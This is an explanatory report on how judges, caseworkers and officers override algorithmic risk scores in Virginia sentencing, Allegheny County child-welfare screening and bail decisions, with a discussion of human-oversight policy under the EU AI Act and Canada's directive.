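In 1994, Virginia abolished parole and lengthened sentences for violent crimes. To free up prison beds, legislators asked for a risk tool and set a goal of placing 25 per cent of less serious offenders in alternatives such as probation (Justia, *2014 Virginia Code*, 2014). The Virginia Criminal Sentencing Commission, which runs the state's sentencing guidelines, built the tool from the records of 1,500 people and introduced it statewide in July 2002. Virginia was the first state to put such a tool into its guidelines, according to *Assessing Risk*. The state makes the tool public.

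The guidelines first recommend a range of punishment. If that range involves jail or prison, a prosecutor or probation officer fills in an extra worksheet. *Risk Assessment*, a description of the system, calls this worksheet Section D. The worksheet covers people convicted of drug offences, larceny or fraud, but excludes anyone with a violent conviction, anyone who sold large amounts of cocaine and anyone whose offence carries a mandatory term.

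The 2002 version predicted whether a person would be convicted of another felony within three years of returning to the community. It used these facts:

- type of offence, and any additional offences
- age and sex
- employment and marital status
- recent arrests or confinement
- earlier felony convictions and adult incarcerations

Being under 30 added 13 points, while five or more earlier incarcerations added only 9.

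The Commission based the cut-off on the legislature's target, rather than on a judgement about how much risk is acceptable, and chose a score that would put the 25 per cent of people with the lowest risk below it. It raised the cut-off by three points in 2004. The cover sheet for anyone below the cut-off has a ticked box marked "Recommended for Alternative Punishment". This means probation or a shorter jail term if the guidelines call for more than 12 months, and no incarceration if they call for less. The worksheets do not give the judge a probability of reoffending.

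### Overrides without reasons

Virginia's guidelines are voluntary, but a judge who sentences outside the recommended range must give a written reason. The court clerk then sends that reason to the Commission, under a section of Justia's *2023 Code of Virginia* (2023).

This rule does not cover most rejections of the diversion recommendation. The Virginia Criminal Sentencing Commission's *2025 Annual Report* (2025) counts a judge as agreeing with the guidelines whether the judge follows the tool's recommendation of an alternative or imposes the usual jail or prison term. A judge can therefore send a low scorer to prison, which is an upward override, without giving a reason. Diverting a high scorer normally does require a reason, because it means going below the range, but the reasons judges commonly give include "judicial discretion", which does not explain the decision.

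Official agreement rates also do not show these overrides. For the 4,225 people assessed in the year to June 2025, the Virginia Criminal Sentencing Commission counted 88 per cent of sentences as agreeing with the guidelines. But judges gave an alternative to only 49 per cent of the people recommended for one, and about a third of those alternatives were jail terms in place of prison. Since 2009, judges' agreement with the guidelines has formally counted when they seek reappointment, but this gives them no incentive to divert low scorers.

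Virginia therefore has no stated criteria to test these upward overrides against. An analyst can only try to infer from the sentences what judges considered.

### What changed after 2002

Stevenson and Doleac (2019), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, used the Commission's records to study the tool's effects. They first compared people just above and just below the cut-off, who should be nearly alike apart from the recommendation. Those just above it were 6 percentage points more likely to go to jail or prison, and their sentences were about 23 per cent longer. The tool's recommendations influenced judges, although judges followed only 44 per cent of its recommendations for diversion.

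To estimate the effect on the whole system, the researchers compared people who were eligible for the assessment with people who were not, before and after its introduction:

effect = (eligible after − eligible before) − (ineligible after − ineligible before)

The second bracket removes changes that affected everyone, such as a general move towards longer sentences. The method assumes that the two groups would otherwise have changed in parallel, and the researchers found no sign that their trends diverged before 2002.

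The tool produced no detectable fall in incarceration or reoffending. Across 77,065 felony cases from fiscal years 2000 to 2004, it raised the chance of incarceration by an estimated 0.3 percentage points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −1.3 to 1.9. Sentences became about 3 per cent longer, but the increase was not statistically significant. The share of people convicted of a new felony within three years of sentencing rose by 1.0 point. In the *Online Appendix* to a later version, Stevenson and Doleac (2023) put the rise at 0.8 points, with an interval from −0.3 to 1.9.

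The mix of people locked up also changed, which these averages do not show. Sentences rose by about 10 per cent for the fifth of people with the highest predicted scores and fell by about 7 per cent for the lowest fifth. The tool only ever recommended leniency, but judges seem to have treated the absence of a recommendation as a warning. Something similar happened with a separate tool for sex crimes, which could only extend the sentencing range that the guidelines allowed. Sentences for rape fell by about 24 per cent after its introduction, perhaps because a low score made leniency easier to justify.

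The nonviolent tool's influence later faded. Judges diverted 45 to 50 per cent of low scorers in the early years and 35 to 40 per cent by the late 2010s. The rate in the Commission's latest report is 49 per cent. The tool's influence may have recovered, but the Commission has since replaced it with two new tools and may count alternatives differently.

### Who got a departure at the same score

The Commission's data did not include race or sex, so Stevenson and Doleac matched them to court records. They then compared people with the same risk score and the same guidelines-recommended sentence. The first two columns below show differences in the chance of diversion, in percentage points. The last column, calculated from the 2023 appendix, shows differences in sentence length among people who also had the same judge. Each figure is adjusted for the other traits in its column.

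| Trait | Diversion, low scorers | Diversion, high scorers | Sentence length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 23 | +6.5 | +5.8 | −23% |
| Female | +3.8 | +4.0 | −12% |
| Unemployed | +0.9 (not significant) | +1.8 (not significant) | −7% |
| Married | not reported | not reported | −7% |
| Black | −1.4 (not significant) | −4.5 | +12% |

Judges diverted 44 per cent of low scorers and 16 per cent of high scorers, so the differences among high scorers are large relative to the average. For Black defendants, the clear disparity is in downward overrides. Judges were less likely to divert them when the tool had not recommended it.

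The score already included the traits other than race, and judges' departures partly offset the effects of some and added to the effects of others. The tool treats youth and unemployment as signs of higher risk, so leniency towards young or unemployed defendants partly offsets their higher scores. It treats women and married people as lower risk, so further leniency towards them counts the same fact twice. A judge might still have a separate reason for leniency, such as not wanting to take a mother from her children.

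Comparing defendants of different ages who have the same score can mislead, because age is an input to the score. Suppose a man of 22 and a man of 50 both score 30. The younger man gets 13 of his points for being under 30 and only 17 from everything else, while the older man gets all 30 from other factors. The older man probably has the longer criminal record. A judge who ignored age would tend to sentence the younger man more lightly, and the comparison would appear to show leniency towards the young.

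The guidelines-recommended sentence reflects the offence and the criminal record, so controlling for it should remove much of this effect. Doing so reduced the estimated leniency only from about 25 to 24 per cent. Judges therefore probably gave weight to youth itself, or to something closely associated with it.

### Youth as a risk and as a reason for mercy

Youth raises the score because younger people are more likely to reoffend. Many judges treat it as a reason for leniency because they think young people are less to blame. Stevenson and Doleac describe the usual grounds for this view: young people's brains are still developing, they are more impulsive, and their peers influence them more. Youth can both raise risk and reduce blame, since a man of 20 may be more likely than a man of 40 to steal again but less blameworthy for having stolen.

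Suppose a judge sets the severity of a sentence by adding *a* × risk to *b* × blame, where *a* and *b* are the weights the judge gives to each. If youth raises risk by *r* and lowers blame by *m*, its net effect on severity is

*ar* − *bm*

The score includes only *r*. If *bm* is larger than *ar*, the judge will be more lenient towards a young person even if the judge fully accepts the tool's prediction. If that person reoffended, an outcome test would count the override as a mistake, although the judge had knowingly accepted the risk.

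Virginia law gives this reasoning some support. The Virginia Criminal Sentencing Commission describes a provision that allows a special commitment of at most four years for first-time offenders who were under 21 at the time of the crime, except for certain offences such as murder and rape. Leniency for the young is thus a recognised part of the state's sentencing, even though the risk assessment does not list youth as a ground for departing from it.

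That tradition does not cover everyone who gets the age points. Stevenson and Doleac defined "young" as under 23 because courts do not usually show such leniency to people in their late twenties. A 28-year-old man gets the same 13 points as a 20-year-old man but has a much weaker claim to be less blameworthy.

Judges' discretion greatly reduced the tool's effect on young defendants. After 2002, defendants under 23 became about 4 percentage points more likely to be incarcerated, relative to older defendants. In simulations where judges always followed the tool, the increase was about 15 points. The 2023 appendix gives simulated increases of 8 to 16 points, depending on the sentences assumed for defendants with low and high scores.

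### Race at equal scores

No similar argument supports harsher sentences for Black defendants. Being Black does not make anyone more blameworthy, no stated criterion allows for the difference, and the Equal Protection Clause forbids judges to punish people more severely because of their race.

Some of the measured disparity has other sources. Among people with the same score, Black defendants' sentences were about 27 per cent longer. The gap fell to 15 per cent among people who also had the same guidelines-recommended sentence, and to 12 per cent (interval 6 to 19 per cent) among those who also had the same judge. These controls could hide unfairness through included-variable bias, because the guidelines sentence depends on charges and past convictions.

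Stevenson and Doleac tested whether the judges were correcting a score that understated Black defendants' risk. They built a second risk estimate that used race and many more facts about each person's record. Holding this estimate fixed left the gap at about 12 per cent. This is evidence against that explanation but does not rule it out, because the second estimate predicted reoffending only slightly better than Virginia's tool (0.591 compared with 0.579, where 0.5 is chance). Judges may also have known relevant facts that were missing from the data.

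Prosecutors also took part in these decisions. In the latest year, about 90 per cent of guidelines cases with a recorded method ended in a guilty plea, and prosecutors often negotiate the sentence. They can see the risk score while they bargain, so some of the disparity may have arisen before the judge saw the case. About 30 per cent of apparently eligible people had no risk assessment, and the Commission's staff told the researchers that this was more common when a plea deal fixed the sentence.

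The tool's introduction did not measurably change racial disparities statewide. But among the half of judges who responded to it most, sentences for Black defendants rose by about 17 per cent relative to those for white defendants. One reason was that, among people facing prison, white defendants were 11 percentage points more likely to score below the cut-off than Black defendants with the same guidelines sentence. The other was that judges showed less leniency to Black high scorers than to white ones.

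Removing judges' discretion would not reliably have narrowed the racial gap in incarceration. In the 2023 simulations, the effect of following the tool on Black defendants' relative chance of incarceration ranged from a 2-point fall to a 3-point rise, depending on which sentences replaced the judges' own.

### Do these departures defeat the tool?

A risk tool can reduce crime without more imprisonment only if it changes who is locked up. Age is one of the best predictors of reoffending, so a judge who refuses to act on it loses much of the tool's benefit, and people are harmed by crimes that a prison sentence would have prevented. On this view, judges who spare high-risk young people are replacing the legislature's policy with their own. Stevenson and Doleac believe this leniency partly explains why reoffending did not fall.

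Sentencing has never been only about prediction. If it were, Stevenson and Doleac point out, jails and prisons should be full of young people. A judge who also weighs blame is pursuing a recognised aim of punishment. They add that earlier research may have overestimated judges' errors by treating every release of a risky person as a failed prediction. In the published version of their study (Stevenson and Doleac, 2024), they say only that the pattern of departures is "suggestive of alternative objectives". This is fair, since sentencing records do not contain judges' motives. Such motives also cannot explain every poor result. In the bail study of 62 judges, most did worse than the tool even when the researchers compared defendants of similar age.

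Virginia's tool recommends diverting low scorers, which is another reason to doubt that leniency towards the young defeats it. Judges who divert young low scorers are following the tool. If they also divert young high scorers, they depart from the guidelines but still serve the legislature's original aim of using fewer prison beds. The 56 per cent of low scorers whom judges did not divert were a more direct obstacle to that aim.

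The tool could also have prevented only a limited amount of crime. Among people who were not incarcerated, the reconviction rate was about 14 percentage points higher in the riskiest tenth than in the safest. Suppose that, out of 1,000 people, judges locked up 50 more from the riskiest tenth and 50 fewer from the safest. Even if incarceration prevented every reconviction during those three years, there would be only about 7 fewer reconvictions, which would lower the overall rate by 0.7 percentage points. Leniency towards the young may have reduced this already small gain.

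Virginia could make youth a stated criterion for departing from the score, which would let analysts test whether judges apply it evenly. The regressions above treat age and race as separate traits, so they do not show whether young Black defendants receive the same leniency as young white defendants. The Commission's public records, described on its page *Sentencing Guidelines Data*, include the scoring factors and the recommendation for each person assessed. Linking these records to court records on race would allow that comparison.

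## Child-welfare screening in Allegheny County

Child-welfare workers in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, use a risk score to help decide which reports of possible abuse or neglect to investigate. They investigate a larger share of Black children than of white children, but the gap would be wider if the score alone decided. *Ghosting the Machine* (Pruss, 2023) cites the county as a place where human discretion corrected an algorithm's bias, unlike Kentucky and Virginia. However, frequent overrides would have narrowed the gap even if workers had made them at random, which weakens the evidence for this claim.

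The screening decision determines only whether to investigate, not who has custody. An investigation can lead to services for the family or to a child's removal.

### The Allegheny Family Screening Tool

The county introduced the tool in August 2016. Its data include records of earlier child-welfare cases, criminal justice, public benefits and behavioural health. Version 1 combined two models. One estimated the chance that someone would report the child again within two years if the county did not investigate, and the other estimated the chance of foster care within two years if it did. Each model gave every child a score from 1 to 20, and workers saw only the highest score for any child in the report. Version 2 replaced Version 1 in December 2018, according to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2019). It predicts only foster care.

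*How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) describes how workers use the screening tool's score. A caseworker takes the call, gathers records, recommends whether to investigate, and then runs the tool. A supervisor reviews the report and the score and makes the final decision. When the caseworker and supervisor both disagree with the score, the caseworker may have decided before seeing it.

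Scores of 15 to 20 count as high risk, 10 to 14 as medium and 1 to 9 as low. If any child scores 18 or more for foster care, Version 1 labels the investigation mandatory. A supervisor can still decide against investigating by documenting a reason, and supervisors did so for 21 per cent of these children. The label is therefore a strong recommendation, and rejecting it is a discretionary override. None of the studies describes a list of permitted reasons, so there are no stated criteria to test these overrides against.

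State law requires the county to investigate some reports, such as those alleging sexual abuse. These made up 21 per cent of reports in 2017, according to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool* (2019). The studies below exclude them.

### A fault that displayed wrong scores

Until December 2017, the tool showed workers the wrong score for some families. Database queries sometimes returned zero when a family had a relevant record, such as past contact with the agency. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) compared the displayed scores with the correct ones and found that most were the same or close, but some were much too low.

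Among families with a displayed score of 11 to 15, workers investigated almost 60 per cent of those whose correct score was higher and about 30 per cent of the rest. The extra investigations seem to have been worthwhile. After investigating, the county accepted for services more than half of the families whose displayed score was too low, compared with 15 per cent of the others.

Workers could have produced this result without noticing the fault. They could still see each family's real history in the county's records, so a worker who never looked at the score would also have investigated more of these families. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that workers might have discovered the fault if the tool had displayed its inputs, which implies that they did not discover it.

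However, workers paid some attention to the tool. In a longer study with the same main title, Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova (2022) found that the investigation rate for reports whose correct scores called for a mandatory label rose from 65 per cent before the tool arrived to 77 per cent afterwards. The rate for all other reports fell from 61 to 49 per cent.

There is less evidence that workers resisted scores that were too high. They investigated 57 per cent of cases with a wrongly displayed mandatory label, compared with 66 per cent of all cases with a label. But the longer study counted only 41 wrongly labelled cases, so the 57 per cent could be off by about 15 points either way. That study also found hints that workers deferred to the wrong labels. They seemed to investigate wrongly labelled families more often than similar families without a label, and these investigations seemed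 less likely to lead to services.

The fault also did not affect families at random. Fogliato and colleagues could partly predict the errors from other facts about the case, so families scored too low may have differed from the rest in ways that would have led workers to investigate them whatever their score.

### Race and poverty at the same score

De-Arteaga and colleagues found no sign that workers were less willing to follow the tool for one race than for the other. Among reports that qualified for a mandatory label, the investigation rate rose for both Black and white children, slightly more for white children. The rate did not vary with neighbourhood poverty.

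Fogliato and colleagues controlled for the score, type of allegation, worker and month. They also calculated scores for earlier reports to compare decisions before and after the tool was introduced in August 2016. Before the tool, the odds of an investigation were about 1.5 times as high for a report involving a Black child as for another report with the same score (95 per cent interval 1.2 to 1.9). The study's estimates imply that the ratio afterwards was about 1.4 for a report with a score of 10 and no mandatory label, and slightly below 1 for a report with a score of 20 and a mandatory label, but these changes were not statistically significant.

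The researchers conclude that workers did not override differently by race, because a higher score raised the chance of investigation about equally for both groups. This test does not compare override rates at the same score. Workers could respond equally to changes in the score and still be more likely to investigate Black children at every score. They would then override low scores more often for Black children and high scores less often. Facts from the call could explain the difference, but the data do not include them.

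The pattern for poverty was less clear. After the county introduced the tool, workers investigated 58 per cent of reports from neighbourhoods where at least a fifth of households were poor and 57 per cent of other reports. With the same number of investigations, the tool alone would have chosen 65 and 54 per cent respectively. Among children with the same above-average score, workers seemed somewhat more likely to investigate those from poorer neighbourhoods, but the result did not meet the study's standard for statistical significance.

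### The racial gap with and without workers

Cheng and colleagues compared workers' decisions with a hypothetical rule of investigating every child with a score of 15 or more. The county then found problems in the data and supplied a corrected version, which the team analysed in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"* (Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues, 2022). The table shows the share of children investigated, counting a child once for each report.

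| | Black | White | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score alone, original data | 71.0% | 51.0% | 20 |
| Workers with the tool, original data | 61.8% | 52.8% | 9 |
| Score alone, corrected data | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 |
| Workers with the tool, corrected data | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 |
| Workers before the tool, corrected data | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 |

The cut-off of 15 makes the score look worse than most other cut-offs would. In the original data, it produced the second-largest gap of any cut-off from 10 to 20. In the corrected data, it would also have led to many more investigations than workers carried out. Fogliato and colleagues kept the number of investigations the same and still found a wider gap for the tool alone (15 points) than for workers (9 points).

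The last two rows of the table are nearly identical, so the gap hardly changed when workers got the tool. According to GroupLens' *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022), a blog post by one of the researchers, the county had credited the tool with reducing the gap from 9 to 7 points. Neither comparison can establish the tool's effect, because the county introduced the tool for every screening decision at once and other policies changed around the same time.

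### Why the gap shrank

Cheng and colleagues' original counts allow a rough comparison of how often workers departed from the hypothetical rule:

| | Black | White |
|---|---|---|
| Score of 15 or more, not investigated | 31% | 35% |
| Score below 15, investigated | 45% | 40% |

(The paper gives 29.5 per cent for one of the shares behind the last figure, but only 19.5 fits its totals.)

Workers were less likely to waive an investigation for Black children when the rule would have required one, and more likely to investigate them when it would not have. The overall racial gap in investigations still narrowed because a larger share of Black children had high scores and could benefit from a downward override, as with Black prisoners in Canada.

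Suppose workers ignore race and override a share *d* of high scores and a share *u* of low ones. The gap then becomes

new gap = old gap × (1 − *d* − *u*)

In the original data, workers overrode about 33 per cent of high scores and 42 per cent of low ones. If they had overridden scores at random, at those same rates for both races, the racial gap would have fallen from 20 points to about 5, but it actually fell to 9.

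This does not prove that workers treated Black children unfairly. Among children with scores below 15, 69 per cent of Black children and 53 per cent of white children had medium scores, so workers may have had better reason to investigate the Black children. The tool also makes no clear recommendation for medium scores, so investigating one of these families is not really an override. The corrected data would also change the rates. But the narrower gap is poor evidence that workers were correcting racial bias in the tool.

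### What workers said

Cheng and colleagues visited the office in July 2021 and observed and interviewed nine caseworkers and four supervisors. Most thought the tool scored families too high if they had a long history with public agencies, and too low if they had little. They said they looked at the whole report instead. In one case, the tool gave a score of 20 to a family whose child was already in custody, and the caseworker saw no point in investigating. In another, a mother had allegedly withheld her daughter's psychiatric medicine. The tool recommended against an investigation, but the caseworker wanted one because the allegation was serious and resembled an earlier report.

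Both are sensible reasons to override, and neither involves race. Several workers said they did not consider race at all, and one supervisor called the smaller racial gap an unintended outcome. But five caseworkers did consider race, because they believed people report Black families too readily. If an agency allowed that as a reason to override, it would have to explain how workers should judge whether a particular report was biased.

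The interviews cannshow why workers made the decisions in the data. Those decisions were three to five years old by then, and the county had since replaced Version 1. The researchers also showed workers the racial gaps before asking them for explanations, which may have encouraged them to find some. Workers were also sometimes wrong about the tool. The county says that for 45 per cent of families, receiving public benefits was associated with a lower score.

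More recent evidence also suggests that workers tend to explain away scores they disagree with. *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Wildeman, 2026) analyses transcripts of caseworkers' discussions. The caseworkers paid attention to very high and very low scores, ignored those in the middle and rarely changed a decision to match the score. When they disagreed with a score, they said that it relied too much on the past or lacked context. Both objections can be true, but workers could raise them against almost any score.

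### Were children safer?

A smaller racial gap could mean that the county spared Black families needless investigations, or that it left more Black children unprotected. The override records cannot show which happened.

Stapleton and colleagues compared the accuracy of the tool alone with that of workers. They counted an investigation as correct if the county removed the child within two years or someone reported the child again within two months, and a decision not to investigate as correct if neither happened. In the original data, the tool was right for 51.0 per cent of children and workers for 46.5 per cent. In the corrected data, the tool was right for 48.4 per cent and workers for 50.4 per cent. The researchers withdrew their claim that the tool was more accurate.

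Even a clear result from this outcome test would have been hard to interpret, because only the county can remove a child, and it is more likely to do so after it investigates. A new report may also come from a feuding ex-partner rather than reflect real danger. Workers said they looked for more immediate signs of harm, such as a child with no food at home.

The best evidence on safety comes from a randomised trial of a similar tool in another county. In *Better Together?*, Grimon and Mills (2025) let teams of workers see the score for some families but not others. When teams could see the score, children had 21 per cent fewer hospital admissions for injuries, although the overall rate of investigation did not change. The researchers estimate that workers using the tool did better than the tool would have done alone, but the trial did not test the tool alone. Only 4 per cent of the children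 were Black, and workers decided in teams of about five, so the results may not apply to Allegheny County.

### Criticism and current status

Critics object to more than the tool's accuracy. Cheng and colleagues cite the political scientist Virginia Eubanks, who argues that the tool is biased against poor families and fears that a county short of money might one day let it decide alone. Another critic they cite thinks debating the fairness of the tool's results distracts from deeper problems in how the state treats families.

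*Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, a county web page, still presents the tool as part of the county's screening process (Allegheny County Department of Human Services). In May 2024, the county published a summary of a second evaluation by Stanford researchers (Allegheny County Department of Human Services, 2024). A federal inquiry into possible disability discrimination, open since 2022, had produced no public findings by July 2026, according to *The Number That Knocks* (PMC Intelligence Desk, 2026), an advocacy newsletter that opposes such tools. The newsletter also reports that the federal government offered $6 million in 2026 for agencies to test predictive tools in child welfare.

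### Differences from prisons and bail

Allegheny's workers have more information than most of the decision-makers in the other cases. They can question the person who reported the family, search the county's records and send someone to the home before deciding, whereas Kentucky's judges decide after a short phone call. De-Arteaga and colleagues note that many of Allegheny's workers had also learned to screen reports before the tool existed, and newer staff might rely on it more.

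A supervisor reviews every report, and workers often discuss difficult ones with colleagues, whereas a bail judge usually decides alone. Under Version 1, a supervisor had to document a reason for declining to investigate a family with a mandatory label, but not for investigating a family with a low score. So records of those reasons would cover only some downward overrides and no upward ones.

The county can also investigate only a limited number of families. A worker who investigates a low-scoring family may have less time for a higher-scoring one, so an auditor who judges each override separately could miss its effect on other children.

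## What human oversight requires of an override

Allegheny County defends its screening tool partly by noting that workers can reject its scores. Green quotes the county's claim that the tool has "few, if any, unintended adverse effects" because workers are willing to use their own discretion. Many governments justify algorithms this way. The argument is sound only if people tend to override wrong recommendations or have another good reason for departing from them.

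### The case against relying on overrides

Green reviewed 41 documents on human oversight, including laws and official guidelines. Twenty restrict decisions made solely by a machine, 14 emphasise that people keep their discretion, and seven require "meaningful" human input without defining it.

He argues that people cannot reliably provide the protection these policies are meant to ensure. They often defer to a machine's advice, a tendency called automation bias, which training reduces but does not remove. When they reject the advice, they often do so in the wrong cases. Explaining how the algorithm works can even increase people's trust in wrong recommendations.

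Green also objects that oversight makes flawed tools look acceptable. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), Wisconsin's highest court let judges use COMPAS scores at sentencing as long as the scores did not determine the sentence. It upheld Loomis's sentence, reasoning that the trial court would have imposed the same one without the score. Green finds this reasoning circular, because a score that is not allowed to change any decision has no use.

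Oversight can also shift blame to front-line staff. After a false facial-recognition match led Detroit police to arrest an innocent man, the police chief and the companies behind the system blamed the investigators, even though the chief had put the system's error rate at 96 per cent.

In Green's view, an agency that expects many overrides should fix the tool or stop using it, rather than rely on overrides. If the agency does not trust the predictions, the fix is to improve them. If the score leaves out something essential, the fix is to add the missing factor.

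### Replies to Green

Some relevant facts, such as threats against officials, are too rare to add to a score. Abandoning the score for everyone just to handle a few such cases would be excessive.

The evidence on people's judgement is also more mixed than Green's conclusion suggests. He acknowledges that Allegheny's staff overrode many wrong scores, though they may not have noticed the fault. A minority of the 62 bail judges chose more accurately than the algorithm. In Wisconsin, judges required unnecessary cash bail less often than the PSA would have. These findings show that people are not always worse than the tool, but not that they can reliably spot its mistakes.

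Much of his evidence concerns accuracy, so it does not count against overrides made out of mercy or for medical reasons. He answers that people who see a risk score give more weight to risk and less to other considerations. The studies he cites for this used simulated decisions by judges, law students and members of the public. In real cases, Virginia's judges still showed leniency to young defendants with high scores.

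### Proof before use

Green would make agencies prove that oversight works before they adopt an algorithm. An agency would first rule out uses that violate basic rights, then ask how much discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is. If the decision needs a lot of discretion and the algorithm is untrustworthy, people should decide alone. If it needs little discretion and the algorithm is trustworthy, the agency can rely mostly on the algorithm. In mixed cases, people should decide alone unless research shows that the algorithm helps them.

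The research would start with laboratory experiments on members of the public, which are quick and cheap, and then move to practitioners. The agency would then publish its case for the tool and seek approval from the public or an elected body. Cambridge, Massachusetts, already has a similar process for surveillance technology. After adoption, the agency would keep monitoring the tool, for instance by checking overrides for racial disparities.

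This standard may be very hard to meet. Even the Wisconsin trial was too small to show whether the PSA made judges more or less accurate. Few prison systems could run a larger experiment, so requiring proof before they use a tool might often leave them without one. They could then return to the subjective classification that scores were meant to replace. Green notes that officials who decide without algorithms still face other constraints on their discretion, but those constraints did not prevent arbitrary classification in the past.

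Results may not carry over to other places or times. Judges were harsher than the PSA in Utah but more lenient in Wisconsin, and the effect of Kentucky's reform faded within a few years. An experiment before adoption can expose a bad design, but detecting later changes in how people use the tool requires continued monitoring.

### How judges decide when a score counts

Interviews suggest that judges often decide case by case whether to give a score any weight. For *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments*, Esthappan (2024) interviewed 27 of the 61 judges who handled bail hearings in four large American courts. The hearings most commonly lasted about five minutes. One judge said he turned to the score when he had no time to read the whole file. Another found scores useful mainly when they were very high or very low.

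Many judges set the score aside when the charge seemed serious. One complained that the tool ignored weapons. Months later, Esthappan watched her detain a low-scoring man accused of battery with a gun that had an extended magazine, because she thought the charge outweighed his score. She at least relied on a fact that the score left out. Other judges discounted a score because they thought it gave too much weight to an old criminal record, so they were disagreeing about a fact the score already includes.

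Judges also used scores to protect themselves politically. One admitted citing the score to justify releasing someone whom a victim wanted locked up. When a score was politically inconvenient, judges habitually said "despite the [risk score]" and added a perfunctory remark about the case. They worried about news stories on people they had released, but faced no similar pressure over people they had detained needlessly. This fits Albright's model of Kentucky judges, in which a recommendation reduces the blame a judge faces for a release that goes wrong.

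### An instrument that judges ignored

Oversight can also fail because nobody looks at the recommendation. In July 2020, Pennsylvania introduced the Sentence Risk Assessment Instrument, which is separate from the prison system's PACT. It adds up points for facts such as age and earlier convictions to give a score from 0 to 18. The sentencing form does not show the score, but if the risk is low or high, it advises the judge to get more information, usually a pre-sentence report.

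Only two of the 15 judges Pruss interviewed regularly consulted the instrument, and neither could recall it affecting a decision to order a report. Several asked her where on the form to find the recommendation. One phoned a supervising judge in disbelief that the county used such a tool. The state sentencing commission's own analysis found no change in how often judges ordered reports as a result of the tool. Pruss had approached 86 judges, and those who agreed to talk probably knew more about the tool than most.

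Distrust of algorithms was usually a secondary reason. Judges already had settled habits about when to order a report, which varied by county. After public criticism, the commission had removed the scores and other controversial parts of the tool, leaving little that judges found useful. Judges were also poorly informed about the tool, partly because its launch coincided with the pandemic. And a report can take 60 days or more, so ordering one could keep a low-risk defendant in jail longer.

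A record of these decisions can seem to show a judge following or overriding recommendations that the judge never considered. A judge who orders a report in every trial appears to follow every recommendation to get one, while a judge who never orders one appears to override them all. An analyst should therefore find out whether judges saw the recommendation before treating a departure from it as a deliberate override.

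### The European Union's rules

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to supply "high-risk" systems in a form that lets the people overseeing them understand their limits, interpret their output, stay aware of automation bias and override any result (European Commission, *Article 14*). The National Law Review reports in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) that recent amendments postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for uses the Act lists, including those in criminal justice, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

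The Act does not apply to any of the seven cases, which are all in the United States or Canada. For similar tools in Europe, the European Commission's *Law Enforcement* page gives examples of high-risk systems, including those that prisons, probation officers or criminal courts use to predict reoffending. It does not mention bail or prison security levels. A bail score that predicts new crimes would probably qualify as high-risk, but one that predicts only missed court dates might not. A custody score that predicts rule-breaking inside prison is also borderline, since much of that is not a crime.

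A simple points form may not count as AI. The Act's preamble excludes systems that only carry out rules written by people, which could describe the Washington form. Official guidance on these questions is new, and the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) were out for consultation in May 2026.

*Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, criticises the Act for placing the duty to make people aware of automation bias on providers, because design and context also cause the bias. For instance, the court, not the software company, decides whether a judge has five minutes or an hour for a case. The paper also identifies problems with enforcing this duty.

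Article 14 does not require agencies to count overrides or compare them between groups. An agency could comply with Article 14 even if its staff overrode recommendations mostly to the detriment of one group, although that might break discrimination law.

Green describes European guidance on a different law, the General Data Protection Regulation. The guidance treats a decision as automated if people agree with the algorithm too often. This gives agencies a reason to want more overrides, whatever their quality. The prison that drew lots, for example, could easily show that its staff often disagreed with the score.

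### Canada's directive

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making applies to federal agencies. In the 2021 version that Green quotes, a decision likely to have a high impact must include "specific human intervention points", and a person must make the final decision. Courts decide bail, so the directive does not cover it.

The Correctional Service is a federal agency, but the directive was written for systems developed or bought after April 2020, and the Custody Rating Scale dates from 1994. A replacement could be covered. Staff already make the final decision on security levels, so requiring a human to make it would alone change little. The quoted wording also does not mention monitoring overrides by group. It was the Auditor General who recommended that the Service monitor its overrides.

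### Overrides that leave no record

Even a complete log of official overrides can omit some of the discretion staff use. For *Overriding (In)justice*, Riley (2024) interviewed 74 people involved in pretrial decisions, 48 of them in Virginia. Pretrial officers there score defendants with a tool and pass a recommendation to the judge. They can override the tool's recommendation if they write a short justification.

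Some officers influenced the recommendation before it was made, by changing the answers that produced the score. One officer described revisiting the questions on employment and drug use when a defendant was close to the cut-off, to see whether a different answer would change the result. The rules leave room for this. In one office, an officer counted people as employed if they worked 20 hours a week, while a colleague required 30.

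Suppose 100 people in group A and 100 in group B score just above the cut-off for release. Officers record a more lenient answer for 30 people in A and 10 in B, which brings their scores below the cut-off. They then override the recommendation to detain for 10 per cent of the rest, or 7 people in A and 9 in B. Override rates at the same score are equal, although officers have recommended release for 37 people in A and only 19 in B. A log of changed answers would show this difference. Without a log, an analyst could look for an unusually large number of people just below the cut-off.

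Some defendants never get a score. Virginia's tool requires an interview in jail, and pretrial officers suspected that jail staff sometimes falsely reported that defendants had declined the interview, to avoid arranging it. These defendants would be missing from a comparison of people with equal scores.

Kentucky has state-run call centres do the scoring, which reduces variation. But its pretrial officers prepare reports on a defendant's finances and past conduct, and Riley points out that the officers can use these reports to steer a judge towards release or detention.

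### The records an audit needs

An agency that wants to test its overrides should keep the following for everyone it scores, including people whose recommendation it follows:

| Record | Why an analyst needs it |
|---|---|
| Raw score, each answer and any later change | To compare people with the same total and find adjusted answers |
| Recommendation and version of the tool | To identify overrides and their direction |
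| Final decision and its date | To identify overrides and put them in order |
| Criteria the person meets, and a reason code for any override | To test whether the criteria predict overrides |
| Evidence for each criterion, such as an incident report | To check that the criterion really applied |
| Decision-maker and approver, with any refused proposals | To separate strict staff from unequal treatment |
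| Race, sex and other group characteristics | To compare groups |
| Later outcomes, with dates and custody level at the time | To run outcome tests |

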